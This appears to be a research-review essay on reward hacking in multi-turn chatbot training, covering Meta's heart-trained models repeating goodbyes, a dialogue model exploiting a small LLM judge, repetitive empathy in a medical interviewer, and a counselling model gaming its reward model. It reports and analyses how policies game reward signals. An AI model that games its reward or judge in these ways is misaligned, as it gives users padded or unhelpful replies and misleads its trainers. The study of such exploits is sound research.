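Users often give a heart as they close a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) provides a useful way to think about this, because it separates whether a user liked a reply from whether the user gave any feedback. Applied to hearts, that gives

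$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{user likes the reply}) \times P(\text{user reacts} \mid \text{user likes the reply})$$

The second factor plausibly rises at the end of a chat, when the user has nothing more to type and a heart is a quick way to sign off. A farewell can then get more hearts than an equally good answer in the middle of the chat. A label of 0 is also ambiguous, because it covers both replies that users disliked and replies that they liked without reacting. Users put hearts on one message in a thousand, so most good replies must have a label of 0.

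This would have done little harm if P[Love] had learned that goodbyes earn hearts only when the user is leaving. To see why it might not have, split its score, before conversion to a probability, into three parts:

$$s(h,y) = a(h) + b(y) + c(h,y)$$

Here $a(h)$ is how likely a heart is at this point in the conversation regardless of the reply, $b(y)$ is how much the reply's wording attracts hearts in any conversation, and $c(h,y)$ is how well the reply fits the history. This split is an illustration, and Han and colleagues did not measure it. During training the policy's four replies all follow the same history, so $a(h)$ is the same for each and doesn't affect which one wins. If the reward model has learned a positive $b$ for "bye" and very little about $c$, the goodbye gets a bonus at every point in the conversation.

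To learn $c$, the reward model needed examples of goodbyes that came at the wrong moment and got no heart. There were probably few of them, because the baseline says "bye" in only 0.72% of its messages, and presumably most of those answer a user who is leaving. The word and the end of the conversation nearly always came together, so the reward model had little evidence about which of the two had led to the heart. In one of the paper's examples, which fits this explanation, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation, and P[Love] scores a reply that says it was nice chatting higher than one that asks how the user is.

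The AUROC of 0.85 would not have exposed the problem, because it compares messages from different conversations, and a model can do well by recognising conversations that are ending. Han and colleagues worried about a related difficulty, that a reaction at the end of a conversation might reflect earlier replies or the user's own messages. They tested whether a classifier trained on separate conversations could still rank two replies to the same one. From each pair in Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons, they kept one reply at random and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. Accuracy was only 3% lower than with standard training on pairs. But those labels came from people who had compared two replies to the same conversation, and nobody had been more likely to label a reply because the chat was ending. The result is therefore weak evidence that a classifier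 trained on heart reactions could rank such replies accurately.

The goodbyes can account for only a small part of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to total hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from tone, since the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

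The paper also doesn't report whether users gave hearts to the unwanted goodbyes. If they did, P[Love] predicted hearts correctly, but hearts were a poor guide to what users wanted. If they didn't, P[Love] was wrong about hearts as well, and retraining it on reactions to the new model's messages might remove much of the problem.

### Missing history or misleading labels

Of the three ways of under-reading described earlier, the labels are the most likely cause of the repeated goodbyes. Each heart is attached to one message, although it may reflect the whole conversation or merely the fact that the conversation is over. A short window does not explain the goodbyes, because P[Love] could receive ten turns of history and the transcript has only five.

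The case also shows why it isn't enough to change the history and see whether a score moves. P[Love] could pass that test through $a(h)$ alone, because its score for every reply would change when the conversation seemed closer to its end. A better test would score a goodbye and an ordinary reply after several histories and check whether their order changes. The ordinary reply should score higher after a greeting, and the goodbye should be able to score higher after a farewell. Han and colleagues don't report such a test.

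P[Love] is also a next-turn reward, so it doesn't account for the loss when an early goodbye ends a conversation the user wanted to continue. The paper suggests that repeated goodbyes may please users in the short term and reduce engagement later, but it gives no retention figures for the trained versions.

The repetition may have a separate cause. Training used single replies to existing conversations, so the policy probably had little practice at continuing after its own unnecessary goodbye. In live use, its first goodbye became part of the conversation history, and language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages.

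In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this copying while training a different Meta model, which plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They removed every emoji from the text that the reward model received, yet the average number of emojis in the policy's replies rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns. The reward may still have favoured cheerful wording that tends to accompany emojis, so the experiment doesn't prove that copying caused the whole increase. In the goodbye transcript, the policy could have learned the first farewell from P[Love] and produced the next four by copying. Replacing the earlier goodbyes with neutral replies and sampling the last turn again would help to separate the effects of P[Love] and copying.

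The comparison with the baseline is still strong evidence that P[Love] caused the overall rise in goodbyes. All three versions started from the same model and had the same kind of single-reply training, so neither factor alone can explain the increase. The weight of 0.3 also produced more goodbyes than 0.1.

The experiment lacks a control in which a second reward model learns from the same hearts but gets different information about the conversation. One run could give P[Love] no history and another all ten turns, with the policy, prompts and weight unchanged. If goodbyes were equally common in both, the amount of history would not be the cause. A further run could keep the ten turns but train P[Love] on comparisons between messages at similar points in a conversation, so that closing messages are compared only with other closing messages. If "bye" then returned to about its baseline rate,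 that would show that the labels caused the increase.

### The proposed remedy and later evidence

Han and colleagues attribute the goodbyes to over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits surface features associated with positive feedback instead of improving its replies. To address this, they tried several weights and preferred the moderate version. For future work, they suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of combining the rewards by weight. They expect the helpfulness reward model to score a goodbye highly when the user is leaving and low in the middle of a conversation.

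That proposal is sensible because the helpfulness model learned from annotators' comparisons of two replies to the same prompt, and such comparisons can teach it when a goodbye fits. But the team didn't test the proposal, and the fall in the helpfulness score is poor evidence that the model penalizes goodbyes. If "bye" was about as common on the helpfulness test prompts as in live use, each extra goodbye would have had to score about 12 points below an ordinary reply to produce the whole drop of 0.25. Something else in the aggressive version's replies must have caused most of the drop.

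Nie and colleagues confirm the link between reactions and endings for a different signal, the thumbs-up. Their users typically gave it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Users also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. This could also explain why the heart-trained models asked fewer follow-up questions. The team judged reward models of this kind unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They kept two, one predicting a thumbs-up and the other predicting whether the user would continue within ten minutes, and used them only to help choose training examples. They describe the study as small and give no figures for these biases.

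They also report that their reward models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply. This bias complicates the idea of under-reading, because such a model does use the history, but mainly to predict whether the user is happy. That corresponds to a large $a(h)$ in the formula above. A longer window would give the model more information about the user's mood without making it any better at choosing between replies.

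The ending bias is only loosely related to the sycophancy that ChatGPT showed in April 2025, although Nie and colleagues connect the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with several other changes. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It explains agreeable replies but does not mention farewells or the ends of conversations. The two companies' live tests are a closer parallel, because OpenAI's small-scale tests suggested that users liked the new GPT-4o, and Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye.

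Another possible remedy is to predict what users do over several later turns instead of one immediate reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Their model predicts 39 signals, including whether the user gains an insight, abandons the session or returns days later. Choosing replies only for predicted agreement made simulated users agree more but write shorter messages. Using a weighted mix of 26 signals largely avoided this. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a policy trained on the mix raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points over the existing model.

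The live test did not separate the effect of looking further ahead from the effect of using more signals. The broader reward did not prevent hacking either. When Zhu and colleagues trained a policy directly on the same mix of signals with GRPO, its average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. Simulated users disengaged more often, even though the reward penalized disengagement.

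## Repeated questions and restatements in models trained against LLM judges

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model against an LLM judge. The model learned several behaviors, including restating details of the conversation, asking needless clarifying questions and copying recent turns word for word. A judge could reward such replies because it missed the earlier turn, which would call for a judge that takes in earlier turns more reliably. It could also have read the turn and still scored the repetition highly, in which case the scoring criteria need to change.

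### Guessing the next line

The model had to predict what a person would say next rather than help a user. The training data came from DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday two-person conversations averaging seven to eight messages. Splitting 11,118 of these after every message produced 76,052 training examples. For each example, the policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote sixteen candidates for the next message. The judge, also Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, compared each candidate with the real message from the dataset. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all of the real message's information, and GRPO trained the policy on the total.

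The average reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the policy wrote out its reasoning first. The policy's average log-probability for the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. That fall alone is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on a few kinds of reply, which makes any particular human line less likely. A human comparison gives stronger evidence. Two annotators compared 100 samples per model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, and the judge-trained models won no comparisons. Reward rose while human preference fell, as expected if the policy is exploiting the judge.

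How much repetition contributed is unknown. Gandhi and colleagues list the exploits in an appendix but don't count them, and the list also includes very long replies and replies that offer several alternative lines in parentheses. They also don't report how common the exploits were before training against the judge. The original model's developers had trained it as an assistant, so it may already have restated details and asked questions often.

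The scoring criteria explain the parentheses well. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to accept an offer, decline it or ask the price. A single guess scores 2 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so it averages 0.67 points. A reply that lists all three always contains the real line's information and scores at least 1 point. Copying a recent turn probably gains points in a similar way, since the next line often mentions the same people, places and times. A clarifying question that repeats those details could gain points too.

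Even a judge that had the full conversation and applied both criteria perfectly could give credit for copied words, because the criteria concern only how close the candidate is to the real line. The paper does not state whether the judge received the conversation. But the policy copied recent turns, so a short window could explain the copying only if it left out nearly all of the history, including most of the last few messages.

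The team tried to block the exploits with better filters, which stopped some of the simpler ones, and with a length-based term in the reward, which led to new ones. This is unsurprising if the judge kept the same criteria, because a filter removes one way of earning the points and leaves the others.

Another copy of the model, trained only to imitate the real lines, also re-asked a question. A speaker had said that their cat ran away, and the model asked whether they knew where she went. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a question the previous turn had already answered. This is only one example, but a judge's score can't have caused it because no judge was used to train this copy.

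### Poor reading or poor taste

All of the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the team did not use in training because of its cost. The small judge, Qwen, may have read the conversations badly, or Opus may have read them no better but given less credit for padding and repetition. The exploits may also have relied on weaknesses specific to Qwen, in which case they would have worked less well on almost any other judge. Scoring the same replies with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which the team had also assessed as a possible judge, would have helped. If the exploits had also worked less well on this second 3-billion-parameter model, that would suggest that Opus's strength was not the reason.

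The checks that Gandhi and colleagues made before training could not settle this. Opus's scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on the two criteria, and Qwen's correlated above 0.5 with Opus's. These correlations guarantee little about how well Qwen agreed with people. If both were exactly 0.5 on the same examples, the correlation between Qwen's scores and the human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

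The test suggested for Meta's goodbyes, which compares two replies after different histories, would be more direct. Here one reply asks again for something the user has already supplied ($y_{\text{rep}}$) and the other moves on ($y_{\text{new}}$). The judge scores both after the full history $h$, and again after a version $h^-$ without the earlier question and answer. The quantity of interest is

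$$\Delta = \big[r(h,y_{\text{rep}}) - r(h,y_{\text{new}})\big] - \big[r(h^-,y_{\text{rep}}) - r(h^-,y_{\text{new}})\big]$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the judge scores the question lower because the user has already answered it. If $\Delta$ is positive, the judge scores the question higher because it is a repeat, which would be a preference for repetition in the strict sense. If $\Delta$ is zero, the judge either missed the earlier answer or gave it no weight. An experimenter can separate those two cases by adding an instruction to the judge's prompt to penalise repeated questions. If $\Delta$ then turns negative, the judge was able to detect the repeat and had lacked only the instruction.

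Training depends only on the first bracket. A judge may penalize a repeated question and still score it above the alternative, perhaps because questions sound attentive. The policy would then learn to repeat questions even though the judge detected the repetition.

### Repeated sympathy in a medical interviewer

A medical study gives clearer evidence about what the judge received. In *DOCTOR-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients and diagnose them. After each reply, an LLM judge gave eight scores from −5 to +5. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1.0, information gathering 0.8, completeness and faithfulness to an expert's answer 0.7 each, and empathy and humility 0.5 each. The turn's reward was the weighted average divided by 5, so it ranged from −1 to 1. A correct final diagnosis earned another 1.0.

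Early in training, Lai and colleagues' model sometimes produced repetitive empathetic statements that raised its empathy score but contained little information. The researchers found these by reading roughly 50 high-reward conversations a day. They call the instances minor and give no count. They also describe a model asking repetitive but safe questions to collect reward, but only as a hypothetical.

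The judge's instructions show why repeated sympathy could increase reward. The judge's input included the conversation history, with the earlier expressions of sympathy. But the empathy criterion covers only whether the language is simple, reassuring and compassionate, so a fifth expression of sympathy can meet it as well as the first. Raising the empathy score from 0 to 5 adds about 0.08 to a turn's reward, which would offset a fall of about three points in information gathering. If rewards are summed across turns, that adds about 0.8 over the maximum of ten turns, nearly as much as a correct diagnosis adds.

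Repeated questions are a less clear case. The interviewer's instructions strictly forbid "repetitive or similar questions", but none of the judge's eight criteria mentions repetition. The judge could still penalise a re-asked question if it detected one, because the reasoning criterion gives the lowest score to a reply that ignores key information from the user. The fear is still reasonable because, in one of the paper's examples, a safe question that failed to address the patient's main request earned 0.719. An extra question of that quality could be worth more than half as much as the right diagnosis.

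As a safeguard, Lai and colleagues added a veto that overrides the other scores. A negative safety score sets the turn's reward to −1, and a negative score for reasoning or accuracy sets it to −0.75. They report, again without a count, that later reviews confirmed the veto and the weights were effective against the repetitive statements. But a sympathetic sentence is rarely unsafe or inaccurate, so the veto would usually apply only if the judge found fault with the reasoning.

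The team did measure the effect of removing the veto. Safety violations rose from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from about four cases to nine in a test of 500. The empathy score fell from 4.39 to 4.19. If the veto had been suppressing a large amount of sympathetic language, one might have expected that score to rise without it, although the score may not reflect repetition at all.

For a separate human evaluation, Lai and colleagues defined coherence partly as avoiding unnecessary repeated questions. MAQuE, a test of medical interviewing, has its own coherence score. The trained model scored 76.2 on it, compared with 69.4 for the model it started from and 75.6 for a version trained without the per-turn reward. These scores are only indirect evidence, but they give no sign that the per-turn reward increased repeated questioning.

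The other result, MAQuE's score for how much of a case the questions cover, is less reassuring. After five turns the trained model scored 0.32, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 0.33. After ten turns it scored only 0.38, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.46. The trained model's later questions evidently added less, and repetition could be one reason. It may also have stopped asking sooner, since its diagnoses were already right 58% of the time after five turns and only 60% after ten.

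### Paying for answers that change the next step

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, took a different approach to teaching a model to ask good questions. No judge scores the question. The reward measures how much the user's answer changes what the policy does next. The training program takes the policy's actual next action, a sequence of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, and computes how probable it was with the user's answer $o_t$ in the history and with a placeholder, "No information found.", in its place:

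$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\big]$$

Under this rule, a repeated question should get almost no reward. If the user has already given an order number, the policy can look up the order whether or not the user repeats the number. But this holds only if the policy uses the first answer. If it has lost track of the number, the second answer will change its next action a great deal, and the policy will be rewarded for asking again. The reward therefore depends on how well the policy tracks the conversation history, rather than on how well the judge does.

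Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the user's answer and the next action, given the history. By this result, a repeated question would earn no reward on average, because an answer that the history already determines carries no new information. But the proof replaces the placeholder with an average over all the answers the user might have given, while the training program uses the placeholder itself, so the guarantee does not cover a policy that forgets earlier answers.

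In practice, repeated questions seem to have earned little reward. On a customer-service benchmark, the team labelled actions as good, meaningless or informative failures, and counted repeated clarifications as meaningless. Good actions earned an average reward of 0.380, and meaningless ones 0.017. The meaningless group also includes invalid tool calls and empty messages, so the average for repeated questions alone could be higher.

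The team tested directly for one exploit, the generic open question. A question such as "Could you tell me more?" might draw out a long answer and change the next action without supplying anything the task needs. The team compared these with targeted questions that ask for a specific item, such as a customer number. The method also has a gate that reduces the weight on information when the policy's attempts at a task differ in how well they succeed, and the team trained a version without it.

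| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions among those turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic open question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Advantage of targeted questions at matched response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
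| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105.3 | 140.7 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. Qwen2.5-7B also did worse on the tasks, averaging 0.400 across the benchmarks without the gate and 0.455 with it. This is good evidence that a reward for information can encourage unhelpful questions when it is too weakly tied to the outcome. But the gate's value never exceeds one half, so removing it may also have increased the total weight on information. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a smaller fixed weight would have worked as well as the gate's adjustments.

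Even with the gate, a generic question earned far more reward than a meaningless action. Some of that reward may be deserved, because "How can I help you today?" is a sensible way to begin. The labels record whether a question was generic, not whether it was repeated, so asking for the same customer number three times would count as three targeted questions.

### Counting repetition during training

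Gandhi's, Lai's and Kong's teams do not report how often, before and after training, their models asked for information they already had. The closest measurements come from agents that search or read documents without a user. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a steady fall during training in how often a paper-reading agent repeats an action with exactly the same parameters. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), a search agent learned to stop repeating futile actions while its average reward rose from about 0.42 to 0.70. The reward depended only on the outcome, with no penalty for length or repetition.

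Reinforcement learning doesn't produce repetition by itself. A search that brings the agent no closer to an answer uses up one of its limited turns, so rewarding the outcome discourages such searches. Rewarding each message may instead encourage repetition if a repeated question earns as much as a new one.

*IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to clarify research requests, subtracts reward for each redundant question. It detects them with a sentence-embedding model, which converts sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity, so it can catch reworded questions that an exact match would miss. To find every re-asked question, a researcher would also have to check for answers the user had volunteered, such as a budget mentioned in the first message. The count should be a share of all questions asked, because training can considerably change how many a model asks, as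 it did for Meta's heart-trained chatbots.

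## A counselling model trained over one turn and over four

A reward model can mark down a repeated phrase only if it receives the earlier replies that used it. In recorded conversations, someone else wrote the earlier replies, so they rarely contain the phrases the policy repeats. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, trained a model to act as a mental health counsellor. They trained it first one reply at a time and then over as many as four, with the reward model receiving the policy's own earlier replies in the longer conversations. The policy exploited the reward both times, but the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model used the longer history.

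### One reply at a time

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model from Alibaba that the team had already fine-tuned for clinical work. Its training prompts came from a set of 10,000 samples of real conversations, and it wrote sixteen candidate next replies to each prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward model scored each reply together with the conversation before it. Sword Health had trained this reward model on preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. GRPO training ran for 200 steps, and each step used 32 conversations and 512 replies.

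The outside measure came from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays a patient with a detailed life story, the model under test plays the counsellor, and an LLM judge rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. Baldo and colleagues used 50 patients and ten-turn conversations. MindEval counts each message as a turn, so each conversation probably had about five counsellor replies.

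| Reward used in training | MindEval, best checkpoint | MindEval, average over steps 150–200 | MindEval, step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Reward model with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 while the reward kept climbing. This widening gap suggests exploitation. Choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints slightly exaggerates the peak, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. But scores from two other judges, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also fell on the same conversations, by 0.26 and 0.50 points.

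Longer replies may account for part of the fall. Baldo and colleagues instructed the judge to lower scores on every criterion if more than a tenth of the counsellor's turns ran past four sentences, and training on the reward model alone made replies longer. When Pombal and colleagues added this rule to their own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average dropped from 3.83 to 3.21. Its score for AI-specific communication, which covers naturalness and repetition, dropped furthest, from 3.11 to 2.05. The same criterion fell furthest in the counselling experiment, from 3.29 to 2.52. It also covers contradictions and lost context, so we can't tell from the score alone which fault grew. Rating the conversations again without the length rule would show how much of the fall came from long replies.

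The judge's ratings also agree only roughly with those of psychologists. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate 60 conversations and compared their rankings with the judge's, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average, and between 0.12 and 0.39 for pairs of psychologists, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That check used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, whereas Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 to save money.

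### Penalties that change during training

The team's remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties for bad habits as the policy acquires them. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies, two from each of sixteen conversations, along with their reward scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that scored above their group's average, because training is making those more common. It writes each flaw as a rule of one or two sentences. Dynalize adds at most one rule at a time, and only if the rule has examples from at least two conversations and doesn't overlap with an existing one.

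A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every reply against the whole list. The list drops a rule when none of the replies sampled at a step breaks it. If $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $v_j(h,y)$ is 1 when reply $y$ to history $h$ breaks rule $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward becomes

$$r_t(h,y) = r(h,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} v_j(h,y)$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a reply that breaks one rule can beat a clean reply only if the reward model scores it more than 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means the reward model gives the reply a 62% chance of being preferred.

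Over the 200 steps, the method found twenty habits in the counselling replies. They included asking two or more questions at once, restating the patient's words at length before asking anything, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise. Baldo and colleagues then checked replies from the policy trained without penalties for all twenty habits. Over 90% of the replies had at least one, and the average reply had more than four, almost three times as many as at the start of training. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two per reply.

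The starting model must therefore have shown about one and a half of these habits per reply. Limits or habits from before reinforcement learning explain that starting level, but not the near-tripling. Single-turn data doesn't explain the increase either, because both policies trained on the same data and differed only in the reward.

The clearest evidence is how often replies began with "Okay". Without penalties, the share grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew in the same way until a rule against the word was added. The only rule that names the word is one against conversational filler, added at step 47.

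Removing the habits lowered the reward only slightly. The gap between 1.00 and 0.92 corresponds to a preference of only 52% in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy evidently found other ways to score almost as well. Its advantage on MindEval was much larger, at 0.45 points. GLM 5.2 had written the rules and played the patient and judge in the test, which could have favoured the method. But the advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two judges, so the result doesn't depend on GLM 5.2 as the judge. The paper reports no human ratings of the two trained policies.

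### Retraining the reward model

A team with a list of exploited habits could try to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies generated during training. The preferred reply in each pair broke none of the rules and had an original reward score above the 75th percentile. The rejected reply answered the same conversation but broke at least one rule. They added these pairs to the original training set of about 30,000 samples, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it.

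MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem, because the old reward model chose the preferred reply in 78.48% of test pairs and the new one in 78.61%. If the exploited habits determine which reply is preferred in only a few of those pairs, a reward model could score the habits very differently with little change in its accuracy.

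The paper describes the fifteen habits that appeared after retraining as mostly different from the original ones, but the full descriptions only partly support this. At least six closely resemble earlier entries, including stacked questions, restatements before a question and menus of options. Another, ending a conversation with a single word such as "Night", was the opposite of the old habits. Many of the original rules had penalised padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much.

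Biases in the original reward model that weren't on the list could also have passed into the new training data, because every preferred reply had scored well with that model. The rules behind the pairs covered only faults in individual replies, so the experiment doesn't test whether better labels could train a reward model to detect when a counsellor has repeated itself or contradicted an earlier answer.

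### When a harmless habit becomes a fault

An opening "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, and a psychologist comparing two such replies might reasonably ignore it. But the patient sees the whole series. If each of five replies independently has a 60% chance of starting with "Okay", the chance that at least two do is 91%. At a rate of 1%, it would be about 0.1%. A reward for each reply adds the same small bonus every time, regardless of how often the word has already appeared.

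Sympathetic replies have the same problem. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found one simple template in 83–90% of the language-model replies it studied, although people rated such replies as very empathic. The paper suggests, but did not test, that readers would notice the pattern only after several interactions.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured how often supporters repeat a tactic, such as giving advice or validating a feeling, in their next reply. The probability was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Repetition had a weak negative correlation (−0.29) with willingness to talk to the model again. These older models had no connection with Sword Health's reward model, so a counselling model could repeat tactics often even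 without it.

The policy being trained didn't write the earlier counsellor replies in the recorded conversations used for single-turn training. If the earlier counsellor never said "Okay", even a reward model that read the history perfectly would have no repetition to penalise when the policy says it. The repetition appears only when the policy continues its own conversation.

Even a reward model that read every conversation perfectly would miss some repetition. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy to write short stories, and by the end of training almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic". Someone who reads only one story has no reason to complain, because the repetition is spread across separate conversations.

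### Four replies with a simulated patient

The multi-turn test let the policy continue its own conversations. Each attempt began with a recorded conversation. The policy replied, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wrote the patient's next message, and this continued for up to four policy replies. The reward model scored each one given the conversation up to that point, including the policy's earlier replies. The reward for the attempt was the mean of those scores:

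$$R = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{4} r(h_t, y_t)$$

GRPO compared this mean with the average for other attempts that began from the same conversation, and applied the difference to all four replies. The policy could therefore be rewarded for a reply that led to higher-scoring ones later. The reward model still scored one reply at a time rather than the whole conversation.

The curves had the same shape as before. With the reward model alone, MindEval scores improved and then declined while the reward kept rising. With evolving penalties, the scores stayed high. The paper shows the multi-turn results only as curves, without exact numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the longer history made the decline smaller.

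The penalty method found thirteen habits this time. Some of them, including stacked questions and questions with built-in options, had also appeared in single-turn training. None of the thirteen rules covers a counsellor repeating its own earlier replies. The closest are a rule against formulaic closing questions and one against retelling details the patient has already given.

That retelling is close to the restatement in the previous section, and it is nearly the opposite of forgetting. In an example from the single-turn run, a patient says that all they can do is pray. The reply lists the grandfather's health, the uncertainty and what is coming up on Thursday, then asks whether there is anything else to discuss.

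No rule mentions repetition across turns, but the policy may still have repeated itself. The instructions to GLM 5.2 required every flaw to be "decidable from a single reply alone". This would discourage rules against opening three replies in the same way or contradicting an earlier answer. In multi-turn training, the method also penalized each attempt only once for breaking a given rule, so once one reply had broken it, the other three could do the same without further penalty.

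The multi-turn list also has no rule against "Okay" or similar filler. Baldo and colleagues had suggested that a reward model might penalise the word for being repeated once it appeared in the history, which would fit the missing rule. But the method added rules slowly and could easily miss a habit, and the list from the retrained reward model lacks the rule too. The paper doesn't report how many replies in the multi-turn run began with "Okay", which would test the suggestion most directly.

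### Whether the reward model used the history

The most likely reason the extra history made so little difference is that most of the exploited habits had little to do with it. A reward model doesn't need the earlier conversation to detect that a reply asks three questions or gives an unrequested lecture, and could still score such replies highly when given every turn. The story-writing experiment supports this explanation, because its reward model had no earlier conversation to miss, yet the score on an outside writing test fell from a peak of 58.9 to 56.0 while the reward kept rising.

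A reward model that penalises repetition might still not eliminate it. Suppose that opening with "Okay" adds 0.2 to a reply's score, and that the reward model subtracts 0.3 if the previous reply opened the same way. Over four replies, always opening with "Okay" changes the total by $4 \times 0.2 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.1$, which is worse than never using it. The best strategy is to use it in two replies that aren't next to each other, for a gain of 0.4. Half the replies would still begin with "Okay", even though the reward model was using the history as intended.

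Researchers could test for this in the transcripts from the multi-turn run by counting how often a reply begins with "Okay" when the previous reply did too, and how often when it didn't. A lower rate after an earlier "Okay" would suggest that the reward discouraged repeats. A higher rate would suggest that the policy was copying its own style, as Meta's team suspected its character chatbots were doing with emojis.

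Multi-turn training may also have introduced a new weakness. In the analysis of Meta's goodbyes, the part of the score that depends only on the history, $a(h)$, cancelled out because the competing replies shared the same history. In the multi-turn run, the attempts share only the opening conversation, so $a(h_2)$, $a(h_3)$ and $a(h_4)$ no longer cancel after the first reply. If the reward model gives higher scores whenever the patient is cheerful, the policy can raise its score by steering the patient towards cheerfulness, regardless of how good its later replies are.

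This part of the score can also carry useful information. In *Poolwise* (2026), Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to pick the best replies from many different prompts, and subtracting each prompt's average score made the selected replies worse for all six. The effect on the counselling policy could therefore have been good or bad. Either way, the multi-turn run changed more than the reward model's access to earlier replies, and a new way to raise the score could have offset any benefit from that access.

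Sword Health could test the reward model alone, which would take less compute than another training run. It could adapt the two-reply test suggested for Meta's goodbyes by rewriting only the openings of the counsellor's earlier replies and checking whether this changes the gap in score between a new reply that begins with "Okay" and one that doesn't. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar check, scoring replies again after replacing the prompt with a generic instruction or the wrong prompt.

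Zhan and colleagues avoid relying on the reward model to notice repetition. Their reward measures how far the mix of tactics in a reply, $Q_t$, differs from the mix in the previous one, $P_{t-1}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_k Q_t(k)\,\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over ten tactics. The reward caps the value at 5 and combines it with an empathy score so that the policy doesn't gain from variety alone. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the best version cut repetition of tactics by 26.3% compared with the untrained model. Since the measure compares each reply only with the previous one, a policy could still alternate between the same two tactics for an entire conversation.

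Isolating the effect of the history in the counselling experiment would require repeating the multi-turn training and changing only how much of the conversation the reward model receives. Baldo and colleagues plan to release their code, but outside researchers can't do this with the original materials because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary. The story-writing experiment would be easier to repeat because its prompts and reward model come from a published benchmark, but its policy writes only one reply to each prompt.

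## Contradictions and rewards that cover the whole conversation

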